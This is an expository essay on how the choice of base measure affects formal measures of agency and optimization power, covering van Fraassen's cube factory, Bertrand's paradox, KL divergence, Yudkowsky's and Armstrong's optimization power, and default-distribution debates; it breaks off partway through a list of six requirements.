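# How the choice of base measure shapes formal measures of agency and power

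## Why counting possibilities requires a choice

Formal measures of agency quantify how strongly a system steers events, how much it can do, or how well a goal explains its behaviour. Part of the interest in them comes from AI safety, where researchers want to recognise a powerful optimizer before it does harm. Nearly all of these measures compare what a system did, or could do, with a range of other possibilities, and the result is high when few of those possibilities are as good.

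Calling possibilities "few" requires a choice of how to weight them, because a range of possibilities has no size on its own. This weighting is the *base measure*. Two people who agree on every fact about a system can still compute different numbers for it if they use different base measures. The problem is much older than the study of artificial agents, and its simplest examples involve coins, planets and iron cubes.

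### Outcomes, rankings and weights

An outcome space is a set of possible results. For a bedroom at the end of the day, the outcomes might be tidy, passable and messy. A preference ordering ranks them, say with tidy first and messy last, but does not specify how much better one is than another. A utility function does this by assigning each outcome a number. If messy is 0, passable is 1 and tidy is 10, someone with those utilities prefers a coin flip between tidy and messy (average 5) to a certainty of passable. If passable is 9 instead, that person prefers the certainty, even though the ranking is the same. Doubling all three numbers and then adding 30 to each would not change any such choice, so the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary.

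Neither object shows how rare a tidy room is. That requires a *measure*, a rule that gives every set of outcomes a non-negative size, such that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up. If the whole space has size 1, it is a probability measure. A base measure can be a prediction of what would otherwise happen, or just a count of cases that nobody believes as a forecast.

Rarity is usually measured in bits. An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. Heads on a fair coin is 1 bit, three heads in a row is 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million event is just under 20 bits.

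Suppose twenty coin flips all land heads. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and if each has equal weight, the result carries 20 bits of information. But someone might record only the number of heads, which has 21 possible values. With equal weight on those, the same result carries log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. Someone who records only "all heads" or "not all heads", and weights the two equally, gets 1 bit. The first answer is right for real coins because of what we know about coins, which is not contained in the list of possibilities. Calling an outcome "one in a million" is meaningful only given such knowledge or a convention that takes its place.

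### The principle of indifference

The traditional convention is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. In *Indifference* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen traces the principle to a 1678 memorandum by Leibniz, and opens with Lagrange's remark that the only difficulty in probability lies in enumerating the cases. A quantity that varies continuously has no separate cases to count, so the principle becomes a *uniform distribution*, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability.

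Eighteenth-century astronomers treated every orbital tilt as equally likely, then argued from the improbability of the planets' alignment to a cause. Measures of optimization use the improbability of an agent's results in a similar way. Daniel Bernoulli, one of van Fraassen's examples, noted that the six known planets all orbit within 7.5° of the plane of the sun's equator. Since an orbit could tilt by up to 90°, he gave each planet a probability of 1/12 and the whole arrangement (1/12)⁶, about 3 in 10 million, or 21.5 bits. Buffon used the tilt between pairs of orbits and took direction into account, which raised the maximum to 180°. Comparing five of the planets with the sixth gave (1/24)⁵, about 1 in 10 million, or 23 bits.

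Another choice that seems at least as natural is to assume that the axis of each orbit points in a random direction, with equal areas of a hemisphere equally likely. An axis then lies within 7.5° of the sun's with probability 1 − cos 7.5°, or about 0.0086, and the probability that all six do is roughly 4 in ten trillion, or 41 bits. Bernoulli's conclusion that something other than chance lined up the planets holds under all of these choices, but this one nearly doubles his figure in bits for the same planetary data.

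### The cube factory

In van Fraassen's best-known example, a factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nobody knows anything else about it. The probability that a cube has a side of at most 1 cm depends on which quantity we assume is uniformly distributed. If it is the side length, the probability is ½, or 1 bit. But a side of at most 1 cm is the same thing as a volume of at most 1 cm³, and the volume can be up to 8 cm³, so a uniform distribution over volume gives ⅛, or 3 bits. A uniform distribution over the area of a face gives ¼, or 2 bits.

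| Uniform in | Density over the side x | Density over the volume v | Probability that x ≤ ½ | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side | 1 | ⅓ v^(−2/3) | 1/2 | 1 |
| face area | 2x | ⅔ v^(−1/3) | 1/4 | 2 |
| volume | 3x² | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

A cube's side length and volume correspond one to one, so neither description leaves anything out. But equal intervals of side length don't correspond to equal intervals of volume. The side lengths from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1 span equal intervals, while the corresponding volumes take up one eighth and seven eighths of the range. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz attributes the problem to the principle of indifference itself, which requires equal probabilities for propositions that are alike in some respect but doesn't specify which respect.

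Many people respond that the question is badly posed, and that the factory's owner should say which quantity is uniform. Van Fraassen thinks this response concedes the objection. The principle of indifference was supposed to make up for missing information, and anyone who already knew which quantity to treat as uniform would not need it. His argument seems right, at least against the naive version.

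Joseph Bertrand had made the same point about a century earlier with a chord drawn at random across a circle. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint is uniform, 1/3 if the two endpoints fall uniformly on the circumference, and 1/4 if the midpoint falls uniformly over the disc. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that indifference requires only that rotating the circle leave the probabilities unchanged, and proves that every number from 0 to 1 is then an admissible answer.

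Philosophers still disagree about what Bertrand's paradox refutes. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that relabelling events need not preserve the probabilities that the principle of indifference gives them. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel (2024) restricts the questions to which the principle applies. Others try to identify one correct measure, using symmetry or the statistical rule called a Jeffreys prior.

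### Carrying a measure along and choosing a new one

Probabilities don't depend on the variables used to describe things. Concluding from the cubes that they do confuses two different operations.

The first operation changes the variable and carries the measure along with it. The resulting measure is called the *pushforward*. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, describes it for signals that pass through a device such as a filter, where the probability of a set of outputs is the probability of the inputs that produce them. Applied to the cubes, this rule turns a uniform distribution over the side into the density ⅓ v^(−2/3) over the volume, which is highest near zero because a wide range of short sides maps to a narrow range of small volumes. The probability of a volume of at most ⅛ is the area under that density from 0 to ⅛, which is (⅛)^(1/3), or ½, so the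 answer is still 1 bit.

The second operation discards the old measure and makes a new assumption about the factory, that the new variable is uniform. It moves you from the first row of the table to the last, whereas a pushforward only moves you along a row.

Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, makes the same distinction for Bertrand's chords. Relabeling the chords changes no probabilities if the measure is transformed along with the labels, but assuming that the new coordinates are uniformly distributed describes a different random process. The probability that a chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2 if a stick is thrown across the circle, 1/3 if two pebbles are tossed onto the circumference, and 1/4 if one pebble is tossed into the disc.

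Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no principle of indifference can pick out the right measure without physical input, at least if indifference means treating all ways of cutting up and stretching the space alike. On the interval from 0 to 2, a measure that stays the same whenever we swap two pieces of equal length must give all such pieces equal probability, so it must be uniform. Now suppose we squeeze the part from 0 to 1 into the part from 0 to ½ and stretch the rest to fill the remaining space. The uniform measure gave the squeezed part probability ½, so the pushforward gives probability ½ to the part from 0 to ½, where a uniform measure gives only ¼. No measure stays the same under both the swaps and the stretching. A notion of size therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Sassoli de Bianchi takes it from the physics of the object thrown.

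### Entropy and KL divergence

Several measures of agency use entropy or KL divergence instead of the probability of a single event. Of the two, only KL divergence makes its base measure explicit.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and n equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ n bits. For a continuous variable with density p, the analogous formula is the *differential entropy*, h = −∫ p log₂ p dx.

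The *KL divergence* of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q),

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of how many bits more probable P makes them than Q does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and otherwise positive, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to something that Q rules out. It is also lopsided, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. Where Q is the base measure, D(P‖Q) is the number of bits by which the behaviour of a system departs from it.

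To see what a change of variables does to the two quantities, replace x by y, where y increases with x, and write s for the local stretching factor dy/dx. Probability has to stay the same, so a density p over x turns into p/s over y, and dy = s dx. For the divergence this gives

∫ (p/s) log₂[(p/s)/(q/s)] s dx = ∫ p log₂(p/q) dx.

The stretching factor cancels inside the logarithm and again outside it, and D(P‖Q) comes out the same. For the differential entropy,

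−∫ (p/s) log₂(p/s) s dx = h + ∫ p log₂ s dx.

There is no second density to absorb the factor, so the average of log₂ s is left over.

If the cubes' side lengths are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the differential entropy is 0 bits for side length but −1.30 bits for volume. The unit also affects the entropy. If the side ranges from 0 to 1 metre, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres raises the entropy from 0 to 6.64 bits. Shannon derived the correction term for a change of coordinates and concluded that entropy in the continuous case is "relative to the coordinate system". He also pointed out that the difference between two entropies does not depend on the coordinates, because both terms shift by the same amount, and that rates of communication are therefore independent of the coordinates too.

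Differential entropy uses length as a hidden base measure. It compares p with a measure that gives equal weight to equal intervals of x, and changing variables from x to y replaces that measure with one that gives equal weight to equal intervals of y. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) reaches the same result by cutting the line into small cells and letting them shrink. The discrete entropy then grows without limit, and what remains after subtracting the infinite part depends on which intervals somebody has "arbitrarily decided to call equal". The lectures fix this by writing the measure into the formula, which turns the entropy into a negative KL divergence.

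A distribution is uniform, or maximally random, only relative to a base measure. *Information Measures for Entropy and Symmetry* (2022) defines entropy with respect to an explicit reference measure. The uniform distribution is then the one whose density relative to that measure is constant, and it also has the highest entropy.

Discrete entropy is what Shannon called an absolute measure of randomness only once the list of outcomes is fixed. For n outcomes, the entropy H equals log₂ n minus the distribution's divergence from equal weights, so the base measure here is a simple count. Splitting outcomes into finer ones changes that count, though renaming them does not. A fair coin toss recorded as heads or tails has 1 bit of entropy. If the observer also records which of four compass quarters the design points to, and all eight combinations are equally likely, the toss has 3 bits.

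KL divergence stays the same when both distributions are re-expressed in another variable, but it still depends on the choice of base measure. Suppose a second factory makes only cubes with sides up to ½, uniformly in the side. The divergence of its output is 1 bit against a base measure uniform in the side and 4.30 bits against one uniform in volume, whether one calculates with sides or with volumes. Of the 4.30 bits, 3 come from making only small cubes and 1.30 from spreading them evenly by side rather than by volume.

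### Merging outcomes

A *coarse-graining* treats several detailed possibilities as one. Suppose the books in a room can be sorted on the shelf, unsorted on the shelf, on the bed, or on the floor. Someone who records only whether the room is tidy merges the first two arrangements into "tidy" and the last two into "untidy". The base measure of a merged outcome is the sum of the weights of its parts. This is another pushforward, through a map that sends several outcomes to one.

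Merging two outcomes with probabilities p₁ and p₂ under P, and q₁ and q₂ under Q, replaces the two terms

p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂)

in the divergence with the single term

(p₁ + p₂) log₂[(p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂)].

If P gives two outcomes probabilities p₁ and p₂, merging them reduces the KL divergence between P and Q by (p₁ + p₂) times a second KL divergence, between the way P and Q divide their probability within the merged outcome. A KL divergence is never negative, so merging never increases the total. The total stays the same exactly when P and Q split the merged outcome in the same proportions.

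Let Q give each of the four arrangements ¼, and let P give ½ to sorted books, 0 to unsorted books on the shelf, and ¼ each to bed and floor. The divergence of P from Q is ½ bit. Merging bed with floor leaves it unchanged, because P and Q both divide that pair evenly. Merging the two shelf arrangements reduces it to zero, because both distributions then give ½ to "tidy". An observer who checks only for tidiness therefore can't distinguish an owner who carefully sorts the books from the base measure.

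Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, proved more generally that no statistical operation on a sample can increase the information it gives for telling two distributions apart, and that only a summary that keeps everything relevant to telling them apart preserves all of it. This information, now called KL divergence, also equals the least upper bound of the values found by cutting the space into finitely many pieces. Gilardoni (2009), in *On a Gel'fand-Yaglom-Peres theorem for f-divergences*, extends this older result to the wider family of f-divergences.

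That bound can be infinite. Suppose a machine cuts every cube to a side of exactly 0.3, and we compare its output with a uniform base measure over side lengths. If we divide the range into 2 equal cells, the divergence is 1 bit. With 1,024 cells it is 10 bits, and each further doubling adds 1 bit. Any finite score for a perfectly precise result on a continuous scale therefore depends on how finely someone chose to divide that scale.

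All of this assumes that when outcomes are merged, their weights in the base measure are added together. If someone resets the base measure to equal weights after merging, the divergence can go up. Suppose P and the base measure Q both give each of the four arrangements a probability of ¼, so that the divergence is 0. Merging three of the arrangements gives P the values ¾ and ¼. The divergence stays at 0 if Q is merged in the same way, but resetting Q to ½ and ½ raises it to 0.19 bits, so a room that nobody has touched appears to depart slightly from chance.

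### What the weights fall on

Formal measures of optimization, power and goal-directedness put weights on outcomes, policies, goals or programs. Weights on outcomes determine how rare a good result is. Policies are rules that give an agent's action in each situation, and comparing an agent with one that acts at random requires weights on them. The result of that comparison can change if the agent gets a second button that does the same thing as the first. The claim that most goals would lead an agent to seek resources depends on how goals are weighted. Measures that weight programs usually halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and that length depends on the programming language.

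## Yudkowsky's optimization power

The simplest measure that puts weights on outcomes is *optimization power*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. A powerful mind steers events towards outcomes that it ranks highly, so someone who knows its preferences can often predict where things will end up without predicting the steps. Optimization power measures, in bits, how small a target the mind has hit compared with the whole space of outcomes.

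### The definition

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a base measure. If there are finitely many outcomes, the base measure can be a simple count:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes).

In an infinite space, sizes take the place of counts. With base measure μ on the outcome space Ω,

OP(x) = −log₂ [μ(outcomes at least as good as x) / μ(Ω)].

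In *How to measure optimisation power*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012) quoted a description of a one-in-a-million solution as one that takes a million random tries to match or beat. He then asked, "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?" The base measure has to define what counts as a random try.

Later that year Armstrong applied the definition to a small example. A system can bring about one of eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, and prefers higher numbers. If it achieves X4, four of the eight states are at least as good, so it has 1 bit of optimization power. If it achieves X6, only X6 and X7 are at least as good, so it has 2 bits. Achieving X7 gives it 3 bits.

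Yudkowsky also reads the number as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable a result this good would be if no optimizer were present. Under this reading, the base measure is a prediction of what would happen without an optimizer, which can differ from a count of possible outcomes. One of his examples is that random reorderings of the letters in a book would almost never produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Weighting the reorderings equally makes counting convenient, but it doesn't predict what a world without playwrights would be like, because the book would not exist in that world.

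*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adopts the predictive reading throughout. It assumes a default distribution over what would happen if the agent did not act or took some default action. Optimization power is the negative logarithm of the probability, under this distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved.

Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on the post compared this to a common mistake about p-values. Bayesian evidence depends on how probable the actual result is under each hypothesis, whereas optimization power adds up the probabilities of all results at least as good, and only under the hypothesis that there is no optimizer. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result counts against an optimizer, even though luck alone would do that well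 only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, so optimization power is evidence only in combination with some expectation of how strong optimizers are.

The score also requires knowing what the system wants. Thirty coin flips produce some string, and a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a mind is justified only if it shortens the total description of events. Specifying a patternless string as the mind's goal takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter, whereas "all heads" takes only a few bits to specify. He adds that a coin that always lands heads still needs no mind, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter explanation. A later proposal by Vanessa Kosoy builds program length into the measure itself.

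### What holds under every base measure

For a single preference ordering, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one. If X6 is better than X4, every outcome at least as good as X6 is also at least as good as X4, so the first set lies inside the second and can't have a larger measure. The scores can tie if the base measure gives no weight to the outcomes that are at least as good as X4 but worse than X6. The worst possible outcome always scores 0 bits.

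Interpreting optimization power as surprise is partly sound, because if the outcome really is a random draw from the base measure, the probability of scoring k bits or more is at most 2^−k, whatever that measure is.

However, luck alone earns a positive score on average. A random draw from Armstrong's eight states scores an average of 1.09 bits. On a continuous scale without ties, the fraction of outcomes at least as good as a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, for every base measure. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, lists this as one of the ways the measure departs from what one might want, because leaving the default distribution unchanged still earns a positive score.

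### What changes with the weights

The table keeps Armstrong's states and ranking but changes the weight of X7, with the other seven states sharing the rest equally. It also includes a second agent with different preferences, which achieves its favourite state, X3.

| Weight of X7 | X4 | X6 | X7 | 50/50 gamble on X4 and X7 | Second agent, at X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1.11 | 2.35 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.90 |
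| 1/8 (equal weights) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 0.81 | 1.49 | 2 | 1.40 | 3.22 |

X4, X6 and X7 come in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them differ. Going from X6 to X7 adds 1.65 bits in the top row and 0.51 bits in the bottom row.

Comparisons between agents with different goals are even less stable. Under equal weights, an agent that gets its favourite state X7 ties with an agent that gets its favourite state X3. The first agent is ahead by more than a bit if X7 is rare and behind by more than a bit if X7 is common. Only the weights differ between the rows. A claim that one system is a stronger optimizer than another with different goals is therefore partly a claim about the base measure.

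The gamble column uses the rule in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which scores an action by the average optimization power of its possible outcomes. Under equal weights, a coin flip between X4 (1 bit) and X7 (3 bits) averages 2 bits, the same as getting X6 for certain. The gamble scores higher than X6 if X7 is rare (2.55 bits to 2.35) and lower if X7 is common (1.40 to 1.49).

Armstrong had already rejected this averaging rule because it ignores how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the ranking is unchanged, so the gamble still ties with X6 at 2 bits, although a half chance of ten trillion is now vastly better than a certain 6. If X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, the certainty becomes far better than the gamble, but the two still tie. *Optimisation Measures* gives a smaller example with three equally weighted outcomes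 of utility 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes scores 0.79 bits despite an expected utility of only 2.

The averages agree with the agent's preferences if X0 has a weight of 1/2, X1 has 1/4, and the weights keep halving down to 1/64 for X5, with 1/128 each for X6 and X7. State Xk then scores exactly k bits, so average bits equal expected utility for an agent with utilities 0 to 7. The gamble scores 5.5 and X6 scores 6, which matches the agent's preference for X6. For any utility function on a finite list, one can choose weights that make the score rise linearly with utility. So when someone uses optimization power to compare gambles, the base measure serves as a utility function, and equal weights imply a particular attitude to risk that the agent may not share.

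Doing without a measure doesn't help much. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) considers how to rate a sequence of states given only a ranking of them, and finds that the only options are to pick out a position such as the worst, best or median state. Adding or averaging requires numbers, and the score in bits that the paper suggests reintroduces a probability distribution. Other proposals use the agent's utilities directly and measure its distance from a default distribution.

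Armstrong also tried treating gambles as outcomes, with a uniform measure over all of them. If there are only two states, good and bad, each gamble is defined by its probability of the good one. A 50% chance scores 1 bit, a 99.9% chance scores about 10, and certainty scores infinity, because no other gamble is as good. If only the two states count as outcomes, with equal weights, certainty of the good one scores 1 bit. A comment on a draft by Alex Altair notes the same behaviour on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, where every result except the exact best point has a finite score.

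### Splitting, merging and padding

Splitting outcomes into finer ones leaves the score unchanged if each outcome's weight is divided among its parts, but changes it if all the resulting states are given equal weight. Suppose a more detailed record distinguishes nine ways for X0 to happen, making sixteen states in total. With equal weights, X4, X6 and X7 now score 2, 3 and 4 bits, one more than before. Describing failure in more detail has raised the scores, even though the system did nothing new. Describing success in more detail lowers them: if the record instead distinguishes nine equally good versions of X7, reaching one of them scores 0.83 bits, down from 3.

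Merging neighbouring outcomes and adding their weights can lower a score but not raise it. If X6 and X7 are both recorded as "excellent", both score 2 bits, so a system that reaches X7 scores no higher than one that reaches X6.

A change of variables has the same effect. If an agent prefers smaller cubes, making one with a 1 cm side in van Fraassen's factory counts as 1, 2 or 3 bits of optimization, depending on whether the base measure is uniform over side length, face area or volume.

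Armstrong's best-known objection concerns the same weakness. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If the printer can print up to ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66.4 bits. The score doubles because there are more possible worse outcomes, although the task is no harder. Armstrong credits the idea to Tim Tyler, whose own example was finding the smallest prime above a million, with an upper limit of either a billion or a trillion.

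The 33-bit increase comes from giving every number equal weight. Suppose the base measure instead picks the number of digits at random and then a number of that length. Zero then has a probability of 1/100 with the ten-digit printer and 1/200 with the twenty-digit one, so the scores are 6.6 and 7.6 bits, and the larger printer adds only one bit. If the base measure were a prediction of what the printer would do without the agent, it might give the longer numbers no weight, and the larger printer would then not change the score.

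A commenter in the 2023 discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of measuring optimization by counting outcomes. Suppose that in one outcome the laws of physics hold, and in a million others they are broken in different ways. Anything that prefers the first outcome gets it, and counting outcomes credits it with 19.9 bits. The commenter argued for a counterfactual prior, meaning a prediction of what would have happened anyway. Such a prior gives the broken laws almost no weight, so the score drops to about zero. On this view, leaving the prior out only hides a choice of prior behind a claim to objectivity.

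A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* had noticed another form of the same problem. If we tried to identify a system's unknown goal by scoring every possible goal and keeping the one with the highest score, we would tend to choose a goal such as obeying the laws of physics, which every system achieves perfectly.

### What the baseline takes for granted

Optimization power depends only on the outcome achieved, the ranking and the weights. Armstrong notes that an idiot king therefore has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He accepts this because the aim is to measure how powerful a system is in its actual position. Other critics wanted the number to reflect difficulty. One commenter on his earlier post compares subtracting two numbers, which is trivial, with finding an assignment of true and false that makes a logical formula true, which can be very hard. It is easy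 to set up the two tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both, and solving either one then counts as the same number of bits.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar complaint in 2008, saying that the measure was never meant to describe how the space looks to a particular search method, since a problem that is easy for one mind can be hard for another. For the same reason, he separates optimization power from how impressive a solution seems to people. People treat solutions that are obvious to them as probable, so they measure improbability against a base level of human intelligence rather than random noise. He thinks this partly explains why many people saw no progress in AI. A program that finds what any person would find gets no credit under the human baseline, even if a snail or a random process would almost never find it.

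*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) compares three base measures for a rocket carrying samples from a distant planet back to Earth. The first treats the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in the volume of space that contains both planets. The second assumes that the fuel will release a certain amount of energy and gives equal weight to every outcome in which it does. The third gives equal weight to the orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The more an observer assumes, the less surprising the arrival on Earth becomes. In Altair's other example, a probe rolls to the bottom of a crater, which surprises an observer who expected it to stay where it landed but not one who knew about the crater.

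### Worlds with and without the agent

Treating the base measure as a prediction of a world without the agent removes most of the arbitrariness of counting states, but Armstrong found a puzzle in it. He called the eight states equally likely, meaning that they would be equally likely if the system did not exist. But if the system does exist, the final state of the world includes it. The state the system achieves is therefore not one of the eight, which are all worlds without it.

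To compute a score, we have to treat X6 with the system and X6 without it as the same state. We have to do the same for X3, although the system would never have allowed X3 to happen. Armstrong concludes that this matching requires a coarse-graining that ignores the system and whatever else differs between the paired worlds.

The preference ordering can sometimes supply the coarse-graining. If a robot cares only about whether a room is tidy, a tidy room without a robot is as good as a tidy room with one. Both belong to the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and the default distribution gives that set a positive probability. But if a robot ranks every world containing itself above every world that doesn't, only worlds containing it can be at least as good as the one achieved. The default distribution gives those worlds zero probability, so the robot scores infinitely many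 bits just by existing, even if the room is a mess. For an agent that cares about its own existence, somebody has to choose the coarse-graining, and the score depends on that choice.

### The default distribution debate

The comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* contain the fullest argument about whether the definition can rely this heavily on a default distribution. Garrett Baker objected that the more we learn about an agent's inner workings, the less its success surprises us, so the definition seems to imply that the agent optimizes less, and that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

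The reply used the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Suppose we are confident, with probability 2047/2048, that the room would be untidy without the robot. If we put the robot in and the room ends up tidy, the robot scores 11 bits, because the default probability of a tidy room was 1/2048. Watching the robot work or reading its code doesn't change the score, which depends only on how likely the room was to be tidy without the robot. Learning more about that default can even raise the score. If we came to think the room had only a one-in-a-million chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot would score 19.9 bits.

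This answers Baker's objection as he stated it, but another commenter raised a deeper one. The commenter argued that the baseline consists of things that did not happen, which exist only in somebody's model of the world, so optimization power would describe our knowledge rather than the system. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the scores are vastly different. A better default distribution might fix this, since tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. But the commenter thought that working out how likely things are by default was "the entire problem".

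The defence was that a controlled experiment removes the need to imagine anything. An experimenter can record what happens in the messy room with the robot in it, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without the robot.

An experiment makes the baseline a fact about rooms instead of a fact about an observer, but the baseline still depends on a choice. If we could restore the room exactly and it behaved deterministically, every run without the robot would end the same way. The default probability of a tidy room would be 0 or 1, and the robot would score infinitely many bits or zero. A figure like 11 bits requires runs with different rooms, occupants or days, and the experimenter decides which differences to include. To be 95% confident that untended rooms end up tidy less than once in 2,048 times, we would also need about 6,100 control runs without a single tidy room.

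The experimenter must also decide what counts as the robot's absence. A flatmate might leave the tidying to the robot but do it half the time if the robot were gone. Removing the robot then gives a default probability of ½ and a score of 1 bit. Leaving it in the room, switched off but looking as if it might start at any moment, might give the original 11 bits. Both controls are reasonable, but they measure different effects of the robot.

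### Forgetting the agent

In *Meaning and Agency*, Abram Demski (2023) asks how an observer could construct the baseline. His example, taken from Yudkowsky, is a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but is confident of reaching the airport. To credit the friend with optimization power, we imagine a driver who turns at random at every intersection and ask how often that driver would do as well.

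The visitor expects a competent driver who wants to reach the airport, not that random driver. Suppose there are ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one route arrives on time. Random turning succeeds once in 59,049 tries, so the friend scores 15.8 bits against the random driver. But if the visitor was 95% sure of arriving on time, the friend scores only 0.07 bits against the visitor's actual beliefs.

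The baseline therefore has to leave out the agency being measured while keeping everything else the observer knows about streets, cars and traffic. People can often do this easily, but Demski suspects that a general algorithm for it would need an "agency detector" to identify what to leave out. If so, we can use optimization power to check whether something we have already picked out is an agent, but not to find agents in an unfamiliar system. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to use the measure that way.

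A commenter defended the baseline with two comparisons. One can judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation, which feels natural enough. One can also compare what happened with the average over all the ways the whole system might have evolved. That average includes the agent, but the other possibilities outweigh it. The commenter acknowledged that this average needs a measure over trajectories. Demski agreed that people make such comparisons successfully, but doubted that the forgetting step had a satisfying mathematical version that did not rely on a way to detect agents.

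Demski's own proposal keeps the observer's actual beliefs as the baseline. Alice regards Bob as pursuing a goal if, supposing she had that goal and learned what Bob chose, she would choose the same thing. For example, a visitor who wants to reach the airport and learns that the friend is turning left would turn left too. The visitor doesn't have to set aside what they know about the friend. The test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas optimization power is measured in bits.

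Demski compares experts in pairs to recover degrees of agency. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she still follows Carol after learning Bob's choice, but doesn't still follow Bob after learning Carol's. A reader showed that such comparisons need not form a consistent ranking. Suppose Bob guesses a hidden coin flip correctly three times in four, and Carol ninety-nine times in a hundred. Dave knows nothing about the coin but announces whether Carol has got it wrong. Alice follows Bob over Dave and Carol over Bob. But she does not always follow Carol over Dave, because she does the opposite of Carol's choice when Dave announces a mistake.

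The test also misses agents that are weaker than the observer. Alice won't copy Bob's chess moves if she plays better than he does, and adults do most things better than children, who are plainly agents. Demski proposes judging such agents from the standpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. Someone has to choose how limited that observer is, and a child may look like an agent to a sufficiently limited observer but not to Alice.

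## Distance from a default distribution

Optimization power uses only a ranking of outcomes, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses utilities to separate these cases. Such a measure must not depend on the arbitrary scale and zero point of the utilities.

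Simple formulas fail this test or a related one. Altair suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the expected utility. A rise from 1 to 2 then scores 1, but adding 99 to every utility makes it a rise from 100 to 101, which scores 0.01.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, considers measuring utilities from the worst outcome and scoring an outcome by the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, the best one supplies 4/7 of the total and scores −log₂(4/7), or about 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome of utility −1,000 raises that score to 1.58 bits, because the other three outcomes then supply almost equal shares. The post warns that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but under its own formula the score approaches ordinary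 optimization power as the added outcome gets worse, so it comes to depend on how the outcomes rank and not on how far apart their utilities are.

### Utility as code length

Information theory offers another way to express utilities in bits. The most efficient code for a probability distribution M uses short descriptions for common outcomes and long ones for rare outcomes, with −log₂ M(x) bits for outcome x. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, turns a utility function u into such a distribution:

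M(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z.

Here α is any positive number, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Describing x then takes log₂ Z − αu(x) bits, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected length of the description.

This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't determine how many bits correspond to a unit of utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4 with α = 1, the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits, so moving from the worst outcome to the best shortens the description by 4 bits. With α = 2, the same move shortens it by 8 bits, although the preferences are the same. The reduction equals the gain in utility times α, and nothing in the agent's behaviour determines α.

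A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that how much someone shrinks the space of possible states need not match how much utility they gain. Suppose someone hates a random quarter of 2^100 states and likes the rest. Steering the world into a liked state shrinks the space by only 0.42 bits, however much the person cares. That figure is the optimization power when all states are weighted equally, whereas Wentworth's code can give a liked state and a hated one lengths that differ by any number of bits.

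*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also splits the expected description length into the entropy of the world's actual distribution and its KL divergence from M. If the entropy is fixed, maximizing utility means making the world resemble M. But M represents the goal, and the formula contains no prediction of what would have happened without the agent, so it can't measure how much the agent changed the world.

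### Six requirements that give back expected utility

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what a better measure should do. It takes a default distribution p, the distribution q that an action produces, and a utility function u. They list six formal requirements:

1. *Continuity.* Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
2. *Invariance under scaling.* Multiplying u by a positive constant changes nothing.
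3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding a constant to u changes nothing.
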